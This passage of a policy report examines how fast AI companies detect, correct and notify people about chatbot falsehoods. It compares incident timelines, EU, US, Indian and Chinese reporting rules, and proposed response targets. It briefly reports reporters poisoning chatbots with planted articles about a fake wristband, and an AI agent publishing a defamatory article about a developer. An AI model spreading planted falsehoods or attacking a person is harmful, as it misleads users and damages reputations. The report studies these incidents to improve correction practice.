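Reporters in China measured how long a falsehood takes to enter chatbots' answers. For a consumer programme broadcast on 15 March 2026, they invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, which supposedly had "quantum-entanglement sensors". They used a marketing tool called Liqing to publish more than a dozen articles promoting it. Two leading AI models began recommending the wristband within hours, according to China Daily. GMT8 Press, a much smaller outlet, puts the time at under two hours in *In‑Depth Analysis Of The "GEO Chaos" Exposed On 315*. After three days, several platforms were recommending it (China Media Project, 2026).

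Because the reporters planted the falsehood, its timeline can't show how long detection normally takes. The programme also didn't name the chatbots, as TechRepublic's *China Probe* points out, so outsiders can't check whether their makers have fixed them. But the three days help explain why delay makes correction harder. If a company takes ten days to correct false articles its agent has published, chatbots from other companies may be repeating them by then.

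### How fast an operator can act

One incident suggests that the people who run a chatbot can change its answers within days. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026, and it correctly contradicted several of President Donald Trump's false claims, including his claim to have won the 2020 election. The White House said the same day that the chatbot would be "updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). By 1 October, the chatbot had stopped answering some questions about past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

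The original answers were right, so this change did not correct an error, and it isn't clear who ordered it. Somebody had apparently got the chatbot to avoid the topic within about two days of launch, while Grok repeated the false ballot deadlines for ten days. Two days is a reasonable standard for a temporary block while engineers look for the cause of an error, but not for a complete repair, because making a chatbot avoid a question is easier than making it answer correctly.

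### Harm that happened and harm that people feared

Reports of these incidents often mix what happened with what might have happened. The OECD runs a monitor that separates the two, labelling an event an "incident" if an AI system has caused harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia*, for example, classes chatbots' use of an AI-written encyclopedia as a hazard because the press reports described no specific harm.

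In the public cases, most of the documented harm fell on the people and news outlets that a falsehood discredited, not on those who had asked the AI system a question. X users accused the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation because he had shared the genuine picture of Mariam Dawwas. Others accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation over another genuine picture from Gaza that Grok had wrongly said was from Yemen. MSNBC faced false accusations of fraud. In these cases, a correction has to reach the accusers and their audience, since the accused already know the truth.

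People also used Grok's answers to dismiss evidence of hunger in Gaza. Atkinson (2025) found in *False claims about Gaza photos* that users had repeated one of these answers on Facebook to cast doubt on pictures of a malnourished two-year-old that Senator Bernie Sanders had posted. Nobody has measured how many people changed their minds because of the posts that used Grok's answers.

The false ballot deadlines of 2024 are closer to a hazard. They concerned the names on the ballot, so someone who believed them would not have turned up late to vote, as the voter in Phoenix did. The officials worried that voters would be confused, but did not identify anyone who had lost the chance to vote. Nobody could have bought an Apollo-9, because it didn't exist, but the same method would work for a real and dangerous product.

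In his first post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual", but he wondered whether a future employer's chatbot would find the article and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite. The documented harm was the several hours he spent writing a reply, which he believes limited the damage. He also thought he was unusually well prepared, because he recognised that the author was an AI agent and knew how such agents worked. Someone with less time or knowledge might have suffered more from the same article.

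No user in these incidents is known to have lost as much as the Australian fireworks firm that missed its chance to contest an $80,000 seizure. That error occurred in a private chat and, as far as anyone knows, nobody reposted it. The number of people who see a falsehood is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms any one of them.

### Which errors become incidents

All these cases except the wristband became known because a falsehood spread widely or somebody with a public platform complained. An error a company's engineers noticed and fixed within an hour would probably leave no public record. Incident collections therefore can't show how long a typical correction takes.

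A simple example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that companies repair 90 per cent of errors after one hour and the other 10 per cent after ten days. The average error then lasts about 25 hours. Suppose also that an error's chance of reaching the news is proportional to how long it lasts. The long errors would make up 96 per cent of the news reports, and the average error in those reports would last 9.6 days. In general, if L is how long an error lasts, the average among reported errors is

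average of L² / average of L

A journalist who collected such reports would conclude that companies usually take more than a week to correct an error, even though they had corrected nine in ten within an hour.

Incident records also omit errors that nobody discovers, which creates the opposite bias. A wrong answer about an obscure rule might mislead a few people a week for years without anyone writing an incident report, so the records could be missing the longest correction times.

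Selection also affects which part of the delay looks longest. Repair took most of the time in most of these incidents, whereas the audit of European takedown delays found that most of the delay came before anyone reported a post. The two findings are compatible because journalists write about an error only after someone has detected it, and usually before the company has fixed it, so a collection of news stories will make detection look quick and repair look slow.

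Grok appears in many of these cases partly because it answers in public, where readers can take screenshots and journalists can check the times. A study that put voting questions to seven other products found many errors in chatbots that do not appear in these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results as reported by NPR. In October 2026, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

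Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in that study. In one, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The researchers found these mistakes by asking questions rather than collecting complaints. NPR published the findings on 2 November, the day before the election, and OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of them. Any voters who got the same answers in private chats would have had little reason to suspect a mistake until it was too late.

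Auditors could measure correction times by asking chatbots the same questions every day. This would show, to the nearest day, when each error appeared and disappeared, including errors nobody had reported. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, described earlier, used daily tests like these, but to study the quality of chatbots' answers. Since Grok returned to the Yazidi claim a day after getting the picture right, auditors should count an error as corrected only after several days of correct answers to several wordings of the question.

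### The timelines side by side

| Incident | First false output | Who noticed | When it stopped | Longest known part of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on ballot deadlines | 21 July 2024 (inferred) | Unclear who was first; state officials complained | 31 July 2024 | Repair, up to 10 days (inferred) |
| Apple's Mangione alert | By 14 December 2024 (inferred) | The BBC, within days (inferred) | Apple announced the suspension on 16 January 2025 | Repair, about a month |
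| Grok on the girl in Gaza City | 27 July 2025 (inferred) | X users, by 28 July | Still repeating the claim on 29 July | Repair |
| Grok on the Boston protest | 18 or 19 October 2025 (inferred) | Journalists, by 20 October | By 20 October | Detection (inferred) |
| Grok on the Tehran video | 7 March 2026 or later (inferred) | X users, then X's head of product | No recorded repair | Repair |
| MJ Rathbun's article | 11 February 2026 (inferred) | Its target, the same day | Agent inactive by 19 February (inferred); article left online | Repair, because nobody could reach the operator |
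| Ars Technica's invented quotations | 13 February 2026 | The person misquoted, within two days | By 15 February 2026 | Too short to divide |
| The Apollo-9 wristband | Before 15 March 2026 | The reporters who invented it | No recorded repair | Not applicable |

In most of these cases, people who had seen the falsehood could learn the truth only by asking again, returning to the same page or happening to read a news report.

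| Incident | Known reach | Notice to people who had seen it | What stayed in circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on ballot deadlines | Millions, according to state officials | None recorded | Posts that shared the answer |
| Apple's Mangione alert | Unknown | None recorded | Screenshots |
| Grok on the girl in Gaza City | Unknown; the accurate post had over 5 million views | Correct replies in some threads | False replies, and posts on X and Facebook |
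| Grok on the Boston protest | Unknown, but influencers and a senator spread it | Correct replies to later questions | Screenshots of Grok's claim and the proposed note |
| Grok on the Tehran video | Unknown | Users' notes on Grok's reply | Grok's false replies |
| MJ Rathbun's article | Unknown | The agent's apology and Shambaugh's own posts | The article |
| Ars Technica's invented quotations | Unknown | A public editor's note | An archived copy, and doubts about the true story |
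| The Apollo-9 wristband | Two AI models within hours, several platforms after three days | The television programme | Possibly the promotional articles |

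## Incident-response rules and what the evidence implies for them

Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents, and other laws make online platforms remove certain content. These rules mostly concern disasters and illegal material, and none of them would have required a company to tell the voter in Phoenix that her deadline was wrong.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

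Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. If such a system causes a serious incident, its provider must report it to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises products. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights (definition quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law.

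Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds no company until December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which sets out the current dates, lists no postponement of Article 73 itself. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

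A separate duty already binds the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of the Act that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns this into deadlines:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
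- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. That report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm, the people affected and what the company has done in response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to "rectify the harm, if possible", and to reduce the related risks. Telling people that an answer was wrong could be one such measure, but the code doesn't specifically require it.

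The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Companies may follow the code or show compliance in another way, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reporting rule, published by CounselStack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

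The definitions, also on CounselStack, are narrow. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

New York will use almost the same definitions from 1 January 2027, under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the Act gives members of the public no right to sue. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns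 enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't extend its deadline by postponing a formal finding.

The public will learn little from either state's reports. Both states exempt them from public-records requests and plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries.

### Rules on removing content

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It requires platforms to decide in a timely manner whether to remove content reported as illegal. They must tell the person who reported it what they decided and, if they restrict the post, give the poster their reasons. Very large platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce wider risks, including those to elections. That duty can cover false but legal statements by a chatbot built into the platform. The Omnibus puts AI systems inside these large services under the AI Office's supervision, according to Cuatrecasas'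 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

India sets a much tighter deadline. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notification.

China comes closest to requiring a correction. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it promptly, remove it, retrain or otherwise fix the model, and report to the authorities. Under its rules on "deep synthesis", which includes AI-written text, a provider that discovers somebody has used its service to spread false information must promptly refute the rumour, keep records and report the case. Those rules have applied since January 2023. The provider doesn't have to contact the people who saw the falsehood. The wording also seems aimed at people who misuse a service, so it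 may not cover the service's own mistakes.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Clock starts | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (no practical effect before December 2027) | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Provider or, in some cases, the system's user becomes aware | National authority |
| EU code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Serious incident involving a highly capable model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Company becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
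| EU Digital Services Act (since February 2024) | Report of illegal content | "Timely" | Platform receives the report | The person who reported it and, after a removal, the person who posted it |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if life is at risk |
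| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Determination or reasonable belief; discovery if life is at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or an appropriate authority if life is at risk |
| India's platform rules (since February 2026) | Official order about unlawful content | 3 hours | Platform receives the order | Nobody who saw the content |
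| China's AI rules (since 2023) | Illegal content, or false information spread with an AI service | "Promptly" | Discovery | The authorities and, for false information, the public |

### Ordinary falsehoods under these rules

The American laws leave out almost every false statement an AI system could make to a user. If a chatbot mistakenly told thousands of people the wrong drug dose and 60 of them died, the harm would pass California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the law would not count the risk as catastrophic. It counts only risks from a model giving expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition also excludes information available in a similar form from other public sources, which would rule out many errors copied from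 web pages.

The EU code would cover those deaths, and probably a single serious overdose, since it includes harm that a model causes indirectly. But the duty begins only after someone has been harmed and the company has learned of its model's role. If the chatbot had given the dose to 100,000 people and nobody was known to have taken it, this would at most count as a "near miss" under the code. Companies have to report near misses only when they form a pattern connected with a serious incident.

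Other cases depend on how regulators read vague terms. DLA Piper notes that industry has widely criticized the Act for leaving much of its definition unclear. If the fireworks firm that missed its chance to contest an $80,000 seizure had been in Europe, its loss might have counted as serious harm to property. A lost vote would count only if somebody showed that the chatbot's error led to a breach of EU law, but national law sets most voting deadlines.

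| Falsehood | EU code of practice | California and New York | EU and Indian removal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug schedule that puts a user in hospital | Yes, within 15 days | No | No, if the chat is private |
| Wrong ballot deadline | Unclear | No | Only if the statement is illegal |
| False accusation of a crime in a public post | Possibly | No | Probably, if it is defamatory |
| Genuine news photograph given the wrong place and date | Unlikely | No | Rarely |
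| Wrong opening year for a museum | No | No | No |

None of these rules requires a company to notify each person its AI system has misled, but EU law already imposes similar duties for products. Under the Digital Services Act, an online marketplace that learns it has carried an illegal product must inform everyone who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. If it can't reach them all, it must publish the information. The EU's product-safety regulation also requires companies to directly notify all affected customers they can identify about a recall, without undue delay. A rule for AI errors could similarly require a direct message to known recipients and a public notice for the rest.

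The reporting deadlines would be far too slow for such messages. If people act on a wrong answer after two days on average, as in the earlier examples, 78 per cent have acted by the end of New York's 72 hours and 99.9 per cent by the end of a 15-day period. Regulators use the reports to investigate causes, so this isn't a defect in the reporting rules. But a company could meet its legal deadline by reporting on day 14 and still not have protected any of the people it misled.

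Almost all the deadlines also start when a company becomes aware of a problem, so a company that doesn't look for errors has less to report. The code partly offsets this incentive. Companies that sign it must monitor outside sources such as news reports and incident databases, and give users and others clear channels for reporting incidents, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. A stronger rule would also require regular tests, because wrong answers given in private chats may go unreported.

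### What companies do now

The largest companies can already stop an AI system from answering questions on a topic. In March 2024, Google said it was restricting which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer and directing users to its search engine instead. Companies can also withdraw a whole model quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. It changed the model's instructions two days later, then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

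These tools work only if somebody notices the problem. After Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies in May 2025, xAI said it would set up a round-the-clock monitoring team to catch bad answers its automated systems missed. Grok's repeated errors about pictures from Gaza came later that summer. The team clearly didn't prevent those errors, though it may well have caught others that never became public.

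Outsiders who report an error may hear nothing back. In a submission to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, Full Fact wrote that it had given Google several rounds of evidence of false statements in AI Overviews and detailed suggestions, but had not heard what steps, if any, Google was taking. Google may have acted without telling Full Fact, but a company that doesn't answer such reports gives people little reason to send more.

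Google's response to a medical error in January 2026 shows the limits of blocking AI answers to individual searches. The Guardian had reported that AI Overviews gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests. Google removed the Overviews for two of the searches, but the newspaper found that slightly different wordings still produced them.

No company in these examples is known to have contacted the individuals who had received a particular wrong answer.

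### Earlier and newer proposals

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drew on how cybersecurity teams respond to attacks. It proposed measures for a model found to be dangerous after release, from limiting what particular users could do to shutting the model down. It also recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, set up dedicated response teams, and agree in advance with business customers that the developer might restrict a service.

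Much of this advice also suits ordinary falsehoods, especially preparing a range of responses less drastic than a shutdown. But the researchers were concerned with catastrophes, where the priority is to stop the model, so the proposal does little for people who have already received a wrong answer. It also doesn't apply to models that anyone can download and run, because the developer can't restrict those copies.

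Full Fact's submission is about Community Notes on Meta's platforms, but it deals with falsehoods directly. The charity wants platforms to rank claims by potential harm and to create a fast track, involving experts, for the most urgent ones. Its own tools narrow more than 200,000 potential claims a day to about 30. Full Fact then considers whether a claim would leave people with a substantially false belief, whether enough people would believe it to cause harm, and whether those people are able and motivated to act on it.

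An AI company needs a similar filter because no company could send a notice about every wrong answer. Even the low estimate for Google's search summaries was about 19 million wrong main answers a day. Full Fact's last criterion matters most here, because it distinguishes a wrong ballot deadline from a wrong museum date. The charity has an interest in the outcome because it campaigns for more fact-checking, but its criteria would work equally well if a company's own staff applied them.

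Regulators are also trying to standardise incident reports. The European Commission (2025) says in draft guidance that reporting under Article 73 should match the framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wherever possible. Common forms would make companies easier to compare, but only on incidents serious enough to be reported to a regulator.

### How fast a response should be

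A company can work out its deadline for notifying people from how long they usually wait before acting. If the average wait is w, the share of people who have still not acted after a delay D is

share not yet acted = e^(−D/w)

This assumes, as before, that people are equally likely to act in every hour. To reach 90 per cent of people before they act, the notice must arrive within about a tenth of the average time they take to act. That time starts when each person gets the false answer, so the company has less time to send the notice if it discovers the error late.

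| Average wait before acting | Delay that still reaches 90% in time | Delay that still reaches 50% in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 13 minutes | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 2 days | 5 hours | 33 hours |
| 2 weeks | 35 hours | Nearly 10 days |

No company can reliably find, check and correct an error in 13 minutes. If people act on an error within hours and could be badly hurt, most of the protection has to come from testing the system before release and from making it decline or refer questions it often gets wrong. A correction notice is still worth sending to people who haven't acted yet, and to people who have acted but can still limit the damage.

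The following targets combine that arithmetic with a judgement about severity. No law requires them. The clock starts when the company receives a credible report or finds the error in its own tests, so it can't gain time by delaying a decision about whether the error is real.

| Kind of error | Stop giving the answer | Notify recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Could kill or seriously injure someone | Within 1 hour | Within 4 hours, with advice for people who have already acted |
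| Could cost someone a right or a large sum by a fixed date | Within 4 hours | Within a day, and at least one full working day before the date if possible |
| Falsely accuses a named person of serious wrongdoing | Within 4 hours | Within 2 days, including a message to the person accused |
| Could cause a loss that people can reverse | Within 2 days | Within a week |
| Trivial | At the next routine update | No notice |

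The two days or so that the America.gov chatbot took to drop a topic would be far too slow for a dangerous drug dose.

A company should rehearse these responses for its busiest days, because a team that meets its targets in a quiet week could miss them during an election. Research by the think tank Demos on the British riots of summer 2024, cited by Full Fact, found that Community Notes took an average of 7.8 hours to appear on relevant posts, but 19.8 hours on the day the riots began.

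### A drug schedule and a museum

Methotrexate is a common treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Patients usually take it once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can be fatal. Suppose 20 people an hour ask a chatbot how to take it, and the chatbot tells two of them to take it daily. At 10 a.m. on Monday, a pharmacist reports one of these answers.

The company should block the topic before it has confirmed the report. If checking took four hours, the block would affect 80 people. The chatbot would direct them to the official patient leaflet, so they would mainly lose a few minutes. If the report is right, the block would prevent eight wrong answers. Even if the report had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, blocking would do more good than harm as long as one wrong answer did over 1,000 times as much harm as sending someone to the leaflet. Giving a patient potentially fatal advice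 is probably worse than 1,000 of those detours, which would take about 83 hours in total at five minutes each.

The company can confirm the main point from the leaflet, which won't take four hours, so it should notify recipients as soon as a pharmacist has approved the wording. Somebody who asked at 9 a.m. on Monday and took a correct first dose then would take the first extra dose on Tuesday morning, so a message at noon on Monday would arrive in time. Somebody who asked the previous Friday may already have taken two or three extra doses. The message should say that the drug is taken weekly, not daily, and that anyone who has taken it daily should seek urgent medical help, even if they feel well.

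One search summary gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. If 1,000 people saw the error and each spent ten seconds reading a correction notice, they would lose a total of nearly three hours, almost certainly for no benefit. Users who receive many such notices may also start to ignore them, including a later one about a drug error. The company should correct the date at its next routine update without notifying anyone.

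The same error would deserve more attention if an agent were about to order a commemorative plaque with the wrong year on it. A company therefore can't give errors about a particular fact a fixed severity rating, because the severity also depends on what its AI system will do with the answer.

### Finding errors and stopping them

Monitoring should combine reports from outsiders with daily tests. A company could write a few hundred questions where a wrong answer would do the most damage, ask each in several wordings and languages, and compare the results with official sources. It would have to recheck those sources regularly, since a test that still used the old Arizona rule as its answer key would mark the wrong deadline as correct. The company also needs a reporting channel that officials, doctors and fact-checkers can use without an account, and a person to answer the reports.

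A company has to build the switch for disabling a single topic before an incident occurs. The switch should cover related wordings as well as those in the complaint, and it should link to an official source. Withdrawing the whole feature can be better when errors are unpredictable, as with Apple's news alerts.

A switch could be used to suppress true but inconvenient answers. The America.gov chatbot was answering correctly about the 2020 election before somebody made it stop. Companies should therefore publish a list of the topics they have blocked and the answers they have corrected, with reasons and dates. Outsiders could then challenge a block, or a "correction" that replaced a true statement with a false one. The list should leave out anything that would identify a user.

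Disputes about the truth are also a reason to keep any legal duty narrow. In 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down an Indian rule that would have let a government unit label online statements about the government's work as false. A duty to notify people would be safer if it covered only errors that the company has acknowledged or that a current official document, a court ruling or a clear measurement can settle. This would include errors about ballot deadlines and drug schedules but leave out many political arguments, for which the chatbot can show the competing evidence.

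Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system may not carry out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into an incident's cause before it informs the authorities. The provider can still respond quickly by saving the model version, its instructions and the pages it consulted, then blocking the topic without changing the model. Keeping that evidence is good practice even when no regulator is involved, since engineers need it to find the cause.

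### Records and privacy

A company can notify people only if it knows what its AI system told them. It needs a fairly small record: the answer, the time, the model version, the sources the system used, and a way to reach the conversation or account. But a record that somebody asked about methotrexate reveals something about that person's health, and keeping it longer puts them at greater risk from leaks and police requests.

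The company can base its decision about when to delete records on how long people wait before acting on an answer. Even if they wait two weeks on average, fewer than one in 500 have yet to act after 90 days, so keeping records longer would usually add more risk than protection. Answers about future events are an exception, since a voter who asked in June about a November deadline would still need a correction in October. The company could keep those records until the date has passed.

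Software can search for the false answer and place a correction in each matching conversation without employees reading anyone's chats. Staff would see only how many conversations it found. A stricter design would send a list of corrections to every user's app, which would compare it with chats saved on the phone, so the company would never learn who had asked. Apple and Google used a similar principle for their Covid exposure alerts. The stricter design wouldn't help people who had deleted the chat or changed phones, and those who choose a private mode should know that the company can't warn them later.

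The alert can also reveal private information. A message on a locked phone should say "We have corrected an answer in one of your chats" without naming the drug. The chatbot can give the details when the user opens the conversation, and experiments provide some support for corrections delivered this way.

### Notices that are hasty, or that revive a rumour

A warning sent before an error is confirmed may be a false alarm, so a company should normally send one only for the first two kinds of error in the table of targets, and follow it with the confirmed answer. For the other kinds, it should confirm the error before sending a notice. If a notice turns out to be wrong, the company should send a correction to the same people through the same channel.

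The fear that a correction will revive a forgotten falsehood has some basis, since posts on X gained extra views after very late Community Notes. Full Fact says the evidence shows that responses such as fact-checks and labels do not strengthen false beliefs. These findings are compatible because extra views do not necessarily mean that more people believed the posts.

The risk of introducing the falsehood to new people comes mainly from public corrections, because a private message goes only to those who already got the wrong answer. A company should therefore issue a public correction if the falsehood is still spreading, or if it can't identify enough of the people at risk. If an old reply has few readers and couldn't hurt anyone, quietly correcting the bot and deleting the reply is enough. But deletion can make an accurate report of the error look invented, so the company should keep a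 copy and list the deletion if somebody has publicly discussed the reply.

### Requirements for each kind of deployment

Every company should have the monitoring, the switch and the evidence described above. The rest depends on where the falsehood went.

| Deployment | Record to keep | Whom to notify, and how | What to clean up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply bot | Every reply, with its views and reposts | The asker, in the thread; readers, by a visible correction if many saw the reply | False replies still gaining views, and other replies with the same error |
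| Private chat assistant | Answers linked to conversations, for a limited time | The asker, in the same chat and by an alert that reveals nothing private | The saved answer and anything the assistant remembers from it |
| Search summary | Each version of a summary, and when and for which searches it appeared | Signed-in users if the error is dangerous; everyone else by a correction above the results | Stored copies of the summary, including those for related searches |
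| Agent that publishes or acts | Every page, message, form and payment it produced | Readers, on the page; recipients, directly | The page itself, and any action that people can still reverse |
| Chain of agents | Which agent received each fact and what it concluded from it | Whoever received the final output, and every agent that received the error | Memories, conclusions drawn from the error, and published copies |

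A company may decide not to record which signed-in users saw which search summary, since such a log would reveal a lot about them. In that case it should be more cautious about showing summaries on dangerous topics, because it has given up most of its ability to warn people later.

When an agent publishes a falsehood online, a correction at the original web address may also reach other companies' chatbots. Full Fact asks the major AI models about claims before and after it publishes its fact-checks, and says the models nearly always use its work within hours. That is encouraging for corrections on well-known sites, though some models still repeated errors in the tests described earlier. Corrections on obscure pages may take longer to have any effect.

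People also need to be able to reach an agent's operator. Scott Shambaugh had to appeal publicly to whoever ran the agent that attacked him, and the agent remained active for days. Any agent that posts in public or contacts strangers should display a working address for complaints, and its operator should be able to stop it within an hour. Hosting services could enforce this by suspending agents whose operators don't answer. An operator worried about harassment could use an address that doesn't reveal their name.

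### Small firms

These requirements would be expensive if every small business had to build its own tools. A dentist who adds a chatbot to a website can't employ a response team around the clock. But the chatbot's supplier can build the topic switch, the search for affected conversations and the alert once, and offer them to all its customers. It should also pass on warnings, because an error in its model could appear on thousands of websites at once.

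The dentist should still be responsible for local facts, such as opening hours, and for telling patients about a dangerous error. If there are few patients, the dentist can simply switch off the chatbot and make some phone calls. A small firm could have longer deadlines for correcting reversible errors, but not for advice that might seriously injure someone, since a wrong dose is equally harmful whatever the size of the company. A firm that can't respond quickly should keep its chatbot from giving such advice.

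Lawmakers could start with a requirement that puts little burden on large companies. Serious-incident reports under the EU code are already meant to cover the group affected and the company's response. The AI Office could ask companies to add how many people received the false answer, how many the company notified, how many opened the notice, and how long each step took. Companies could publish the same figures for errors that fall below the legal threshold. With these figures, researchers would no longer have to guess how many people a direct notice reaches.
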